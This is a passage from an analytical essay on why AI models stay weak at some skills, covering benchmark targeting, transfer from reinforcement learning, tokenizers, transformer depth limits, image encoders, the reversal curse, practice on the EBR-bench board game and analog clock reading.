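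That comparison covers models only up to early 2025, and newer figures suggest that the speeds differ. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with companies' records of their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. Naam's comparison is rough, because the benchmark figures are extrapolated from general-capability scores and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated.

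### Whatever can be measured becomes a target

Developers also use benchmarks to decide what to work on. They compare their scores with those of rivals and adjust training until the scores rise. This tends to improve scores more than the abilities they are supposed to measure, and to improve measurable abilities more than the rest. After several years, most of the remaining weaknesses will be in abilities that nobody measures well, such as noticing which part of a messy problem matters.

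A small difference in effort can produce a large gap between skills. Suppose each generation of models closes half of the remaining gap with people on measured skills, but only a tenth of it on unmeasured ones. After four generations, the gap with people has shrunk by 94% on measured skills and by 34% on unmeasured ones. Anyone who then builds the first benchmark for an unmeasured skill will find what looks like a sinkhole. That gap may disappear once developers train for the benchmark.

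This would help explain why exam results predict a person's other abilities better than a model's. Someone with a leading model's scores in science and programming would usually also know when to ask a question or abandon a bad plan, because people tend to acquire these skills together, whereas developers can train a model for the exams alone.

The argument can become circular, because its defenders can explain a closed gap by saying that developers must have been measuring the skill, and an open one by saying that nobody measured it well enough. TASTE offers a test of the argument, because it scores a skill that was previously hard to measure. The argument will look strong if models soon match researchers on TASTE but still judge proposals in other fields badly, and weak if their judgement improves equally in fields that have no benchmark.

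### One ability or many

How badly a neglected skill suffers depends on how much it benefits from training on everything else. Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Benchmark scores would rise together even in a contingent world, because customers want models that can do many things and developers therefore pay for progress on all of them. Since scores would also rise together in a deep world, the single component behind half of their variance doesn't show which possibility is closer to the truth.

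Training on a single task has produced both narrow and broad abilities. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text, but they beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI saw a little evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models. Anthropic had focused on coding agents, and its models excelled at that work but were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. That example is out of date now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although Anthropic may simply have begun to invest in mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which is stronger evidence because they would have less need for such tasks if all abilities improved together. But they might buy specialized tasks even if training on them also improved other skills.

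A good test would use an unusual task that no developer had trained for. If scores on it rose in step with general capability, that would be evidence for the deep world, while flat scores would point to the contingent one. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

In a contingent world, a lasting gap is the normal result of neglect, and a developer can close it by paying for data and training. In a deep world, general progress should improve even neglected tasks, so a lasting gap suggests that something blocks progress on that task in particular.

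Researchers can also measure transfer directly by training a model in one domain and testing it in others. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came from either a checker, which compared the final answer with a known one, or a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score whole responses. The table gives percentage scores on four benchmarks.

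| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
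| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Performance in mathematics and programming improved by similar amounts regardless of the training, while performance in conversation depended much more on the prompts and the reward. Training on many more questions with checkable answers did not make up the difference. A model trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

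Yin and colleagues emphasize this conversational shortfall, but their results also show considerable transfer. Training on mathematics with a checker produced 45% of the improvement from chat training on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. Some of this transfer may reflect the low starting point, because a model fresh from pre-training has little practice at answering requests.

After chat training, reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%, so the improvement in mathematics was not just better formatting. But most of the gains in mathematics and programming appeared after training on only 1,000 prompts, too few to teach a model much mathematics. Pre-training had probably taught the model most of what it needed, and almost any further training helped it use that knowledge.

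*When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar pattern with the same base model. The model's mathematics score rose by about 20 percentage points whichever domain supplied the training data. Science improved somewhat after training on other domains, but logic and puzzles improved mainly when the training included them.

One reading of both studies is that reinforcement learning transfers well to skills that pre-training has already covered, and poorly to others. If so, tasks that lag because pre-training data are scarce would also gain little from training on other tasks. Frontier models are far larger than the ones in these experiments and may show more transfer.

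The results also show that success can be rewarded even when it is hard to check. Setting up a reward model takes many human judgements, but the model can then score any number of responses with little further effort. This works for conversation, where ordinary people know what they prefer. It will be harder for research proposals, since even experienced researchers often disagree about them.

### Plentiful data and quick learners

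One objection to the data explanation is that some gaps persist where data seem plentiful. The internet has billions of photographs, and researchers have known about the counting problem since CLIP. The best reply is that few of those photographs come with a count, so useful examples may be scarce.

This reply can be tested by training a model on millions of varied scenes labeled with correct counts. If the model still miscounted new kinds of scenes, a lack of examples would no longer be a good explanation. Fine-tuning models on images of clocks is an experiment of this type.

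The reply also raises the question of why developers haven't already bought or generated the missing examples, which would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Most likely, counting is one of thousands of minor skills they could work on, and customers have more urgent requests. Epoch AI writes that in a contingent world, every percentage point of improvement "must be paid for".

Another objection is that people learn the same skills from far fewer examples. A child can learn to count toys without studying millions of captioned photographs. Defenders of the data explanation can reply that children also see continuously, can move the toys as they count them, have adults to correct them, and have an evolved head start in picking out objects. These are good points, but the difference remains, because adults can learn an unfamiliar counting task from one explanation.

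In the quantization model, τ is the number of examples needed to learn a skill, and people seem to have a much lower τ than networks. If networks had a high τ for every skill, all their skills would arrive later by the same factor, in the same order. That would explain why networks need so much data in general, but not why counting lags behind algebra. One skill falls behind the others only if its examples are unusually rare or its own τ is unusually high. Michaud and colleagues assume the same τ for every skill, so in their model only rarity can delay one. In a real network, the architecture or the learning method might make some skills need far more examples than others, and models could then lag on those skills even with plenty of data.

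## The view that gaps come from the architecture or the learning method

If the architecture or the learning method makes a skill unusually hard to learn, even unlimited data of the same kind may not be enough to teach it. This possibility deserves attention mainly because rival companies build similar systems. Most of their language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which a fixed stack of layers processes the input tokens. The models learn mainly by predicting the next token, and they usually stop changing when training ends. If one of these shared features blocks a skill, every company's models will lag on it for generations of models, however much data they train on.

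The case for this view rests on three kinds of claim that need different evidence. The first is that no network of a given design can do a task under stated conditions, which a theorem can prove. The second is that current models with that design do the task badly, which measurements can show. The third is a forecast that later models will do it badly too. The forecast doesn't follow from the theorem, because developers can change the design or work around its limits. A measured failure doesn't show that the design is to blame, because the models may have had too little training on the task.

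### Letters inside tokens

Language models became notorious in 2024 for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Before text reaches a model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with a number. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the piece contains two r's.

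If a network received text as letters, it could learn to detect the letter r once and use that for every word. Because it receives tokens instead, it has to learn the spelling of each one separately, and GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. Training text rarely spells words out, since human readers can see the letters. The tokenizer therefore raises the number of examples a network needs to learn spelling, but not the number it needs for most other skills.

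The best evidence comes from changing a model's design. In *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta trained a model that reads bytes, which in English text are single characters. It scored about 54% on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation, while a token-based model trained on the same amount of data scored about 28%. Another token-based model, trained on 16 times as much data, did no better than the first, so at that scale, at least, changing the input helped where adding data of the same kind did not.

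Tokenizers hide letters from a model, but the model can still learn how each token is spelled, because the spelling never changes. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of single tokens in GPT-J, an open model. The classifiers could tell whether a token contained a given letter about nine times in ten. No theorem rules out letter counting by a token-based model, but the model has to learn spellings that a human reader can see.

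Models now get around the problem by writing the word out one letter at a time. A single letter usually has its own token, so the three r's in "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y" are three copies of the same token, which are easy to count. A model with a code tool can also count them with one line of Python. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened both habits, since a program can check a letter count instantly.

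Most models still use a tokenizer because reading single characters would take much more computation. An English token averages about four characters, so inputs would be about four times as long. A transformer compares each position with the others, and the computation for those comparisons would grow about sixteenfold. (The Byte Latent Transformer avoids most of this by grouping bytes into larger patches.) The weakness in letter counting came from the models' design, but it largely disappeared from everyday use without a change to that design.

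### A fixed number of layers

The limit with the strongest mathematical support is on how much a transformer can compute before it produces a token. Every token passes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. Each layer processes all positions at once, which makes training fast, but a long chain of dependent steps has to fit into the available layers.

One example is tracking shuffled cups. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the cup in position 1, and someone makes eight swaps.

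| Swap | Positions exchanged | Where the ball is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 and 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 and 4 | 4 |

A person follows the ball through eight steps in order. A network can use fewer steps in sequence by combining neighboring swaps before working out where the ball is. The first two swaps together exchange position 1 with 3 and position 2 with 5, wherever the ball is. One round of combining turns eight swaps into four rearrangements, a second leaves two, and a third leaves one, which sends position 1 to position 4. Combining n swaps takes about log₂ n rounds, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the network's number of layers stays fixed.

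Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They considered transformers whose internal numbers have limited precision, with a number of digits that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Any such transformer, they proved, computes nothing in one pass that a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit could not also compute. Two classes of problem matter here:

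- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their gates can take any number of inputs and can check whether most of them are on.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

In both cases the number of gates may grow only as a polynomial of the input length. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer of this kind can follow five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. Four cups are easier because the rearrangements of four objects have a structure that fixed-depth circuits can use.

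That "if" still matters. In January 2026, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described the separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ as widely believed but unproven. AI proofs settled many famous questions in complexity theory the following autumn, but apparently not this one. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recounts several of these proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He reports that on November 23, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. That result concerns circuits that add and multiply, and neither it nor a proof of P ≠ NP would separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

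Wide belief in a conjecture is also somewhat weaker evidence for it than it used to be, because OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain search problems take. Aaronson responded by lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, the theorem would no longer rule out tracking the cups in one pass, but that wouldn't show that a transformer could do it.

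Some limits on depth can be proved without such an assumption. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves one for tasks in which a model must look up one answer, use it to look up the next, and so on. For any fixed number of layers, some task of this kind requires the layers to become much wider as the input gets longer.

The theorems explain much less about ordinary failures than people often assume. If one round of combining takes two layers, a network with 100 layers could complete 50 rounds, enough for about a thousand trillion swaps. If such a network loses track of the ball after 30 swaps, it is far below the limit in the theorem, and more likely it never learned to combine swaps. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of rearrangements and found that some of them learned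 to combine neighboring steps in roughly this way.

Chain of thought avoids the limit altogether. The model writes down the ball's position after each swap, so for the eight swaps above it writes 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 1, 4. To produce each number, it needs only the previous number and the next swap. Each number becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model runs through all its layers once per swap, and the available depth grows with the length of the problem. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer allowed to write a number of tokens proportional to the input length can do this kind of tracking for any fixed number of cups. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

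These proofs show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* studies this problem for a small transformer that has to follow a path through a set of connected points. Rewarding it only for correct final answers can teach it to write out the path step by step, but only if the training data include enough easy cases with short paths. Even when writing out steps would let a model get past a limit of its architecture, whether it learns to do so therefore depends on the data.

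Writing out a thousand swaps takes at least a thousand tokens, and an error in one position carries into every later step. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would finish 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time, unless it checked its work.

Models have become much better even without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests the model on short tasks without chain of thought and estimates its time horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. Astra answered nearly all of the tasks correctly, so the estimate is rough, and anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. An earlier study with the same tasks, using data up to April 2026, gave a median prediction that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra did especially well on tasks that need several steps in order, such as looking up a value that points to another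 value. These results don't contradict the theorems, which are about inputs that grow without limit, but they suggest that the theorems are a poor guide to what the next model will do in a single pass.

### What an image encoder discards

In the usual design, a language model receives a photograph through two other networks. An image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into a form that the language model can use. The language model can't recover information lost in these steps, so if two different pictures produced identical numbers, no amount of reasoning could tell them apart.

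The simplest loss is resolution. A popular version of CLIP, which many open models used as their encoder, takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. When a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to fit, a cat 60 pixels wide shrinks to 5 pixels, about a third of the width of a patch, so several cats standing close together could share one patch.

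The encoder's training causes a subtler loss of visual detail. CLIP learned from captions, so its training did little to preserve details that captions leave out. Two photographs of a dog may have the same caption even if the dog faces left in one and right in the other.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP represented as nearly identical but that a vision network trained without captions represented as clearly different. It tested models with questions about the differences in 150 such pairs, such as which way an animal was facing, and gave credit only when a model answered correctly for both pictures. GPT-4V scored 38.7%, people scored 95.7%, and guessing would give 25%. The score exaggerates how often such failures occur, because the pairs were chosen for CLIP's failures. Still, the result shows that a weakness in one encoder can predict errors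 in a complete system, even one whose developer had not disclosed which encoder it used.

Later work attributed some of the gap to the language model. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2025), Fu and colleagues gave models visual tasks such as judging which of two points was closer to the camera or finding the same point in two pictures. They compared answers read directly from the vision encoder's output with answers from the complete model. The complete models did much worse, often near chance. The language model had failed to use detail that the encoder preserved, so a better encoder would not have helped much on these tasks.

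The connecting network can also do damage. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li and colleagues (2025) compared which pictures were most similar to each other before and after this network, and found that 40% to 60% of a picture's nearest neighbors changed. That alone doesn't prove that the language model lost anything it needed, because the network can rearrange information without destroying it. But the change went along with worse results when the researchers used the network's output to search for pictures.

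The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle where the loss occurs in counting. GPT-6.1 failed to list every object correctly in 30 of the 50 crowded artificial scenes, so in those scenes something went wrong before any adding began. The encoder might have merged neighboring shapes, or the language model might have misread the encoder's output. The small benefit of extra reasoning on the pictures in Humanity's First Exam fits both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers would have to train a simple classifier to read the number of objects from the encoder's output, as Fu and colleagues did for other properties, but outsiders cannot do this with closed models.

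Models can also work around the encoder's limits. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop and enlarge parts of a picture while it reasoned, so that small details went through the encoder again at a higher resolution. The computation needed rises quickly if the model can't locate the relevant parts. To cover a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels at full resolution with the encoder described above, a model would need a grid of 12 by 9 crops and about 62,000 patches, instead of 576. It would also have to avoid counting a cat twice when the edge of a crop cut it in half. Cropping therefore replaces a vision problem with one of keeping track of what has been counted, which is better suited to written reasoning or code.

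A language model cannot tell two pictures apart if its encoder gives them the same output, but developers can replace the encoder, feed it larger pictures or train it together with the language model. Joint training would help only if it rewarded capturing the missing details. Anyone who forecasts that models will keep miscounting because of their encoders is therefore assuming that developers will also keep neglecting the training data.

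### Facts learned in one direction

A model can learn a fact and still be unable to state it the other way around. Berglund and colleagues (2023) called this the "reversal curse". They trained existing models further on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could then complete sentences that presented the facts in the same order, but when they were asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same training data.

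The training objective is a plausible explanation. When a sentence gives the composer's name before the title, predicting the next token requires the network to make the title more probable after the name, but not the name more probable after the title. Training on that sentence therefore strengthens the link in only one direction, and more sentences in the same order would only strengthen the same link.

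Berglund and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. The model named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts. Web pages about an actor mention the actor's mother far more often than pages about the mother mention the actor, so a lack of training data that goes from parent to celebrity could explain the difference.

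The failure applies to facts stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the sentence about Hawthorne is in the prompt, models easily answer the question in either direction. So they can infer the reversed fact from the sentence, but training on that sentence alone doesn't teach it to them.

Changing the training data reduces the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. The models became far better at reversed questions. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) used a more general method in which they had a model read the training documents and write down what followed from them, then added these inferences to the training data.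 This uses the model's ability to reason about text in its prompt to make up for what it doesn't learn in training.

A defender of the architectural view can fairly reply that these remedies don't fix the underlying problem. Reversal is only one of many inferences that a fact supports. For example, someone who learns that Anna is older than Ben and that Ben is older than Carl can infer that Anna is older than Carl. Developers can't write out every such inference. On this view, a better learning method would enable a model to make these inferences without having them written out.

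Results from other training objectives give this reply some support. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained a model called LLaDA to fill in words hidden at random places in a text, so it often had to predict earlier words from later ones. They tested it and GPT-4o on lines from famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o supplied the next line about 83% of the time but the previous line only 34% of the time. LLaDA supplied the next line about half the time and the previous line only slightly less often. Its two scores were closer together mainly because it was much worse than GPT-4o at supplying the next line, but it was also somewhat better at supplying the previous one, despite having far fewer resources behind it.

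Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that transformers fail to reverse facts because they represent the same thing differently depending on whether it comes first or last in a sentence. They built a model that predicts internal representations of concepts instead of words, and it learned to reverse facts without reversed data. The experiment was small and used artificial facts, so it shows that another method is possible but not that it would work at the scale of a leading model.

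The reversal curse is a measured weakness of one combination of training objective and data, and changing either one reduces it. It matters less for a model that can search the web, because the search puts the fact into the prompt, where its order makes no difference. It matters most when a model has to notice on its own that two things it learned separately are related, because no one has asked a question that would lead it to search.

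### Weights that stop changing

The last proposed limit is that a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. A person who does a job for a month gets better at it, but a model has the same weights on its thousandth task as on its first. It can keep what it learns on the job only in its context (the text it can process at one time) or in notes that it can reread. Some experts AISI interviewed thought that human-level AI would be impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after release. AISI adds that current systems arguably have no natural mechanism for this.

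Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models improve with practice. The models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. A player can complete up to 21 objectives in the part that Epoch AI uses, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training, and because it needs little spatial reasoning, so poor vision can't explain poor play.

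In the first version, described in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and the instructions encouraged them to take notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the models could experiment in the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert player's 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but they started higher and did not learn faster.

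The models' tactics show what they were failing to learn. Enemies and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and a day in the game ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue, and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The deck has 24 cards, and Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula in which one further card leaves the deck each round:

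rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

This gives 15 rounds for the expert, 7.7 for the two models and 5.3 for random play. The models had about half as much time as the expert to complete objectives, and they didn't correct the mistake that caused this.

The models also explored too little. Players build their own decks, and the best deck may be worth twice as many objectives as the worst. Depending on the model, between half and all of the practice games used the same one of 32 basic deck types.

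One of Epoch AI's experiments bears on whether the models' fixed weights were to blame. It suggests that poor notes were only part of the problem. When the models received a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but remained well below the expert, so even very good notes of this kind would not have made them play well. A later guide with specific, step-by-step instructions had a larger effect. The models could evidently follow specific instructions better than they could apply general advice.

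But Epoch AI itself thought that focused training could plausibly improve play at this and similar games, and that AI companies had probably not made such training a priority. On that reading, the flat scores on EBR-bench showed the limits of the training data.

Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch AI hired, praised the game but thought that the test's set-up failed to bring out what models could learn. Models could carry lessons forward only through their notes and compaction summaries. The point at which compaction started made a surprising difference. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, almost three objectives, when compaction started at 250,000 tokens than when it started near the context limit, but the early start lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points.

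Epoch AI then changed how it measures learning. A model now plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two playthroughs. In a separate run, it plays only twice and is told to score as high as possible immediately. The difference between the two scores is its gain from eight rounds of practice. At the time of the July audit, these gains were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

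Total scores also rose, partly for a reason unrelated to steady learning: GPT-6 Astra discovered how to exploit a single card that lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports. This was legitimate play, since the best of the 13 people in Epoch AI's human baseline had used the same card. But Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure more than the discovery of one trick. Since then, it has seen leading models average above the human median and occasionally match the best person's score.

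In the most recent report, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou finds that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This may conflict with Opus 5.5's earlier gain of five objectives, although that gain came from only one of several settings. The comparison with people is also inexact. People can play the game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI compared their last two playthroughs with their first two. The players knew that the first two would not count, which may have lowered those scores and made people seem to learn more than they did.

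These models improved while their weights stayed the same, so fixed weights alone cannot have caused the flat scores in July. Newer models were better at taking and using notes, and the same ability presumably helped GPT-6 Astra work out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

Another benchmark also suggests that simple forms of memory can work well. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives systems 301 tasks in six sequences of related tasks and measures how much they benefit from the earlier ones. The two best of its 12 systems simply kept their earlier experience in the context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained as much this way as it did inside Claude Code, Anthropic's more elaborate coding harness, at an average cost of about $30 instead of $39. The listed models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may rank differently.

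The case for changing the weights is stronger over longer periods. Ten playthroughs take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, while someone learning a profession practices for thousands of hours. Notes on that much experience would not fit into the context, so a model would have to look up the right ones, and some skills are hard to put into words. Epoch AI tried 18 playthroughs instead of 10 and found that the extra practice had little effect, but it stopped those runs in September, before the models that learn best from practice came out. Nobody has yet published a test of whether those models would keep improving or level off.

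## Experiments that can tell the explanations apart

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in training data, size, design and training method, so when a gap closes, outsiders can rarely tell which change closed it. Experiments that change only one thing are much more informative. The table shows what should happen to a gap under each explanation.

| One change | If the test is at fault | If data or rewards are thin | If the architecture or learning method is limited |
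|---|---|---|---|
| Better harness | Gap mostly disappears | Little effect | Gap shrinks only if the harness does the blocked step |
| More training examples of the task | Little effect | Gap closes, even on held-out variants | Familiar versions improve, but held-out variants stay hard |
| New architecture or training objective, same data | Little effect | Little effect | Gap shrinks |
| Larger model, same data | Little effect | Gap shrinks slowly | Little effect, unless size was the limit |
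| More thinking time | Little effect, unless the test cut reasoning short | Small effect | Gap shrinks if the model lacked steps, but not if it lacked information |
| Same task in another format | Gap disappears once the question is clear | Gap is smaller in formats common in training | Gap is smaller in formats that avoid the blocked step |

Experiments that change the data or the architecture separate the explanations best. Results from other experiments are often ambiguous. Extra thinking time, for instance, may help because the network has too few layers to do the task in one pass, or because training gave it little practice at answering immediately. Improving the harness can show that a test understated an ability, but it doesn't explain the gap that remains. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, but the cause of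 the remaining gap is still unknown.

### Why shared failures settle little

If ten companies' models all fail at a task, that is only weak evidence that their common architecture cannot do it. The companies also train on much the same web pages and pictures, and they compete for the same customers, so they tend to neglect the same skills. Suppose someone considers thin data and a limited architecture equally likely, and thinks the probability that all ten models would fail is 90% if the data is thin and 95% if the architecture is limited. Seeing all ten fail should raise their confidence in the architectural explanation only from 50% to 51%.

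The mistakes that models share can be more revealing. Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025), in *Lost in Time*, showed seven models a clock without a second hand that read 12:53. Two OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen2 answered 10:10, and a fifth model answered 10:09. Watch advertisements conventionally show about 10:10, and pictures of clocks on the web are heavily skewed towards that time. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 10:10 for 73% of real clock pictures and GPT-5 for more than 20%, although few of the clocks showed that time.

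The models almost certainly learned to answer 10:10 from their training data, but the data may not be why they misread the clocks. A model that cannot make out the hands, for whatever reason, does best to guess the most common time.

### Reading analog clocks

Clock reading is a useful test case because researchers have varied several of the factors in the table. The main benchmark is ClockBench, which Alek Safar launched in September 2025 with 180 clock faces. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best of the first 11 models read 13.3% of the faces correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In mid-September, Illingworth found GPT-5.6 Sol in the lead with 66.7%, against a human baseline of 90.7%.

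The gap shrank from 76 points to 24 in a year, which is too fast for a sinkhole. But when models did misread a clock, their median error was one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people, according to Stanford HAI.

#### More pictures of clocks

Fu, González and colleagues (2025) tested the data explanation in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* by fine-tuning models (training them further on a small, specialized dataset). An early version of GPT-4o consistently failed to read their computer-drawn clocks, but after fine-tuning it read new clocks of the same kind fairly accurately.

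The newer GPT-4.1 could already read these clocks, so Fu and colleagues also drew clocks with distorted dials and clocks with thin, arrow-tipped hands. They fine-tuned the model on 300 pictures from each set and tested it on 150 random times.

| Clocks | Average error before | Average error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 232 seconds | 34 seconds | 85% |
| Distorted dial | 1,381 seconds | 784 seconds | 43% |
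| Thin hands with arrowheads | 3,727 seconds | 2,894 seconds | 22% |

These figures come from the preprint. The later journal version used 5,000 synthetic pictures. Stanford HAI's summary describes the same pattern, in which the models improved on familiar styles but not on photographs of real clocks or on clocks with unfamiliar features such as distorted dials and thinner hands.

Fu and colleagues interpret the preprint's results as the model's failure to transfer its learning to other types of clock. But the fine-tuning apparently included 300 thin-handed clocks, so the model was also slow to learn from direct examples. Those examples barely improved its reading of thin-handed clocks, although the same number of pictures of another kind of clock made its reading of that kind nearly perfect.

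The model mixed up the hands on 45 of the 144 thin-handed clocks that Fu and colleagues could classify, and those 45 account for 84% of the total error. It could judge the direction of a single thin hand almost as accurately as a normal one. When a picture contained only an hour hand, the model's average error was 6.5 degrees for a normal hand and 8.1 degrees for a thin one. Fu and colleagues suspect that the training clocks were too alike, so the model learned to tell the hands apart by thickness, whereas a person would also use their length.

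Stanford HAI concludes instead that the difficulty comes less from training data than from the way models combine visual cues. Its evidence is that a model judges direction much worse when it confuses the hands. On the 45 clocks where GPT-4.1 confused the hands, its error for the hour hand averaged 84 degrees, compared with 7 degrees on the others. But two hands pointing in unrelated directions are 90 degrees apart on average, so a model that read both directions perfectly and then swapped the hands would also show an average error of about 90 degrees.

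The clocks on which the model identified the hands correctly provide better evidence. On these, it still misjudged the hour hand by 7.3 degrees, compared with 2.4 degrees on normal clocks. One unusual feature therefore seems to interfere with how the model reads the rest of the picture. The cause could be a limit of the architecture or training on clocks that rarely combined unusual features.

The fine-tuning results rule out some simple explanations. GPT-4.1's architecture doesn't prevent it from reading a clock, since its average error on normal clocks fell to about half a minute. The difficulty of the test doesn't explain the errors either, because people can read the altered clocks easily. A few thousand similar pictures do not produce a general skill, but it is still unknown whether more varied pictures would. Five thousand clocks from one drawing program may teach a network little more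 about hands than a few dozen would, so a fair test of the data explanation would vary the number of styles as well as the number of pictures.

#### Changing the viewpoint, thinking time or prompt

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed up with synthetic clocks and gauges in *State Beyond Appearance*. When they changed only the camera angle or the lighting, and not the reading on the dial, the accuracy of current models dropped sharply. They then compared how Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model, represented the pictures internally. For 77% of the pictures, the one with the most similar representation showed the same reading. The model also barely distinguished 12:00 from 12:01.

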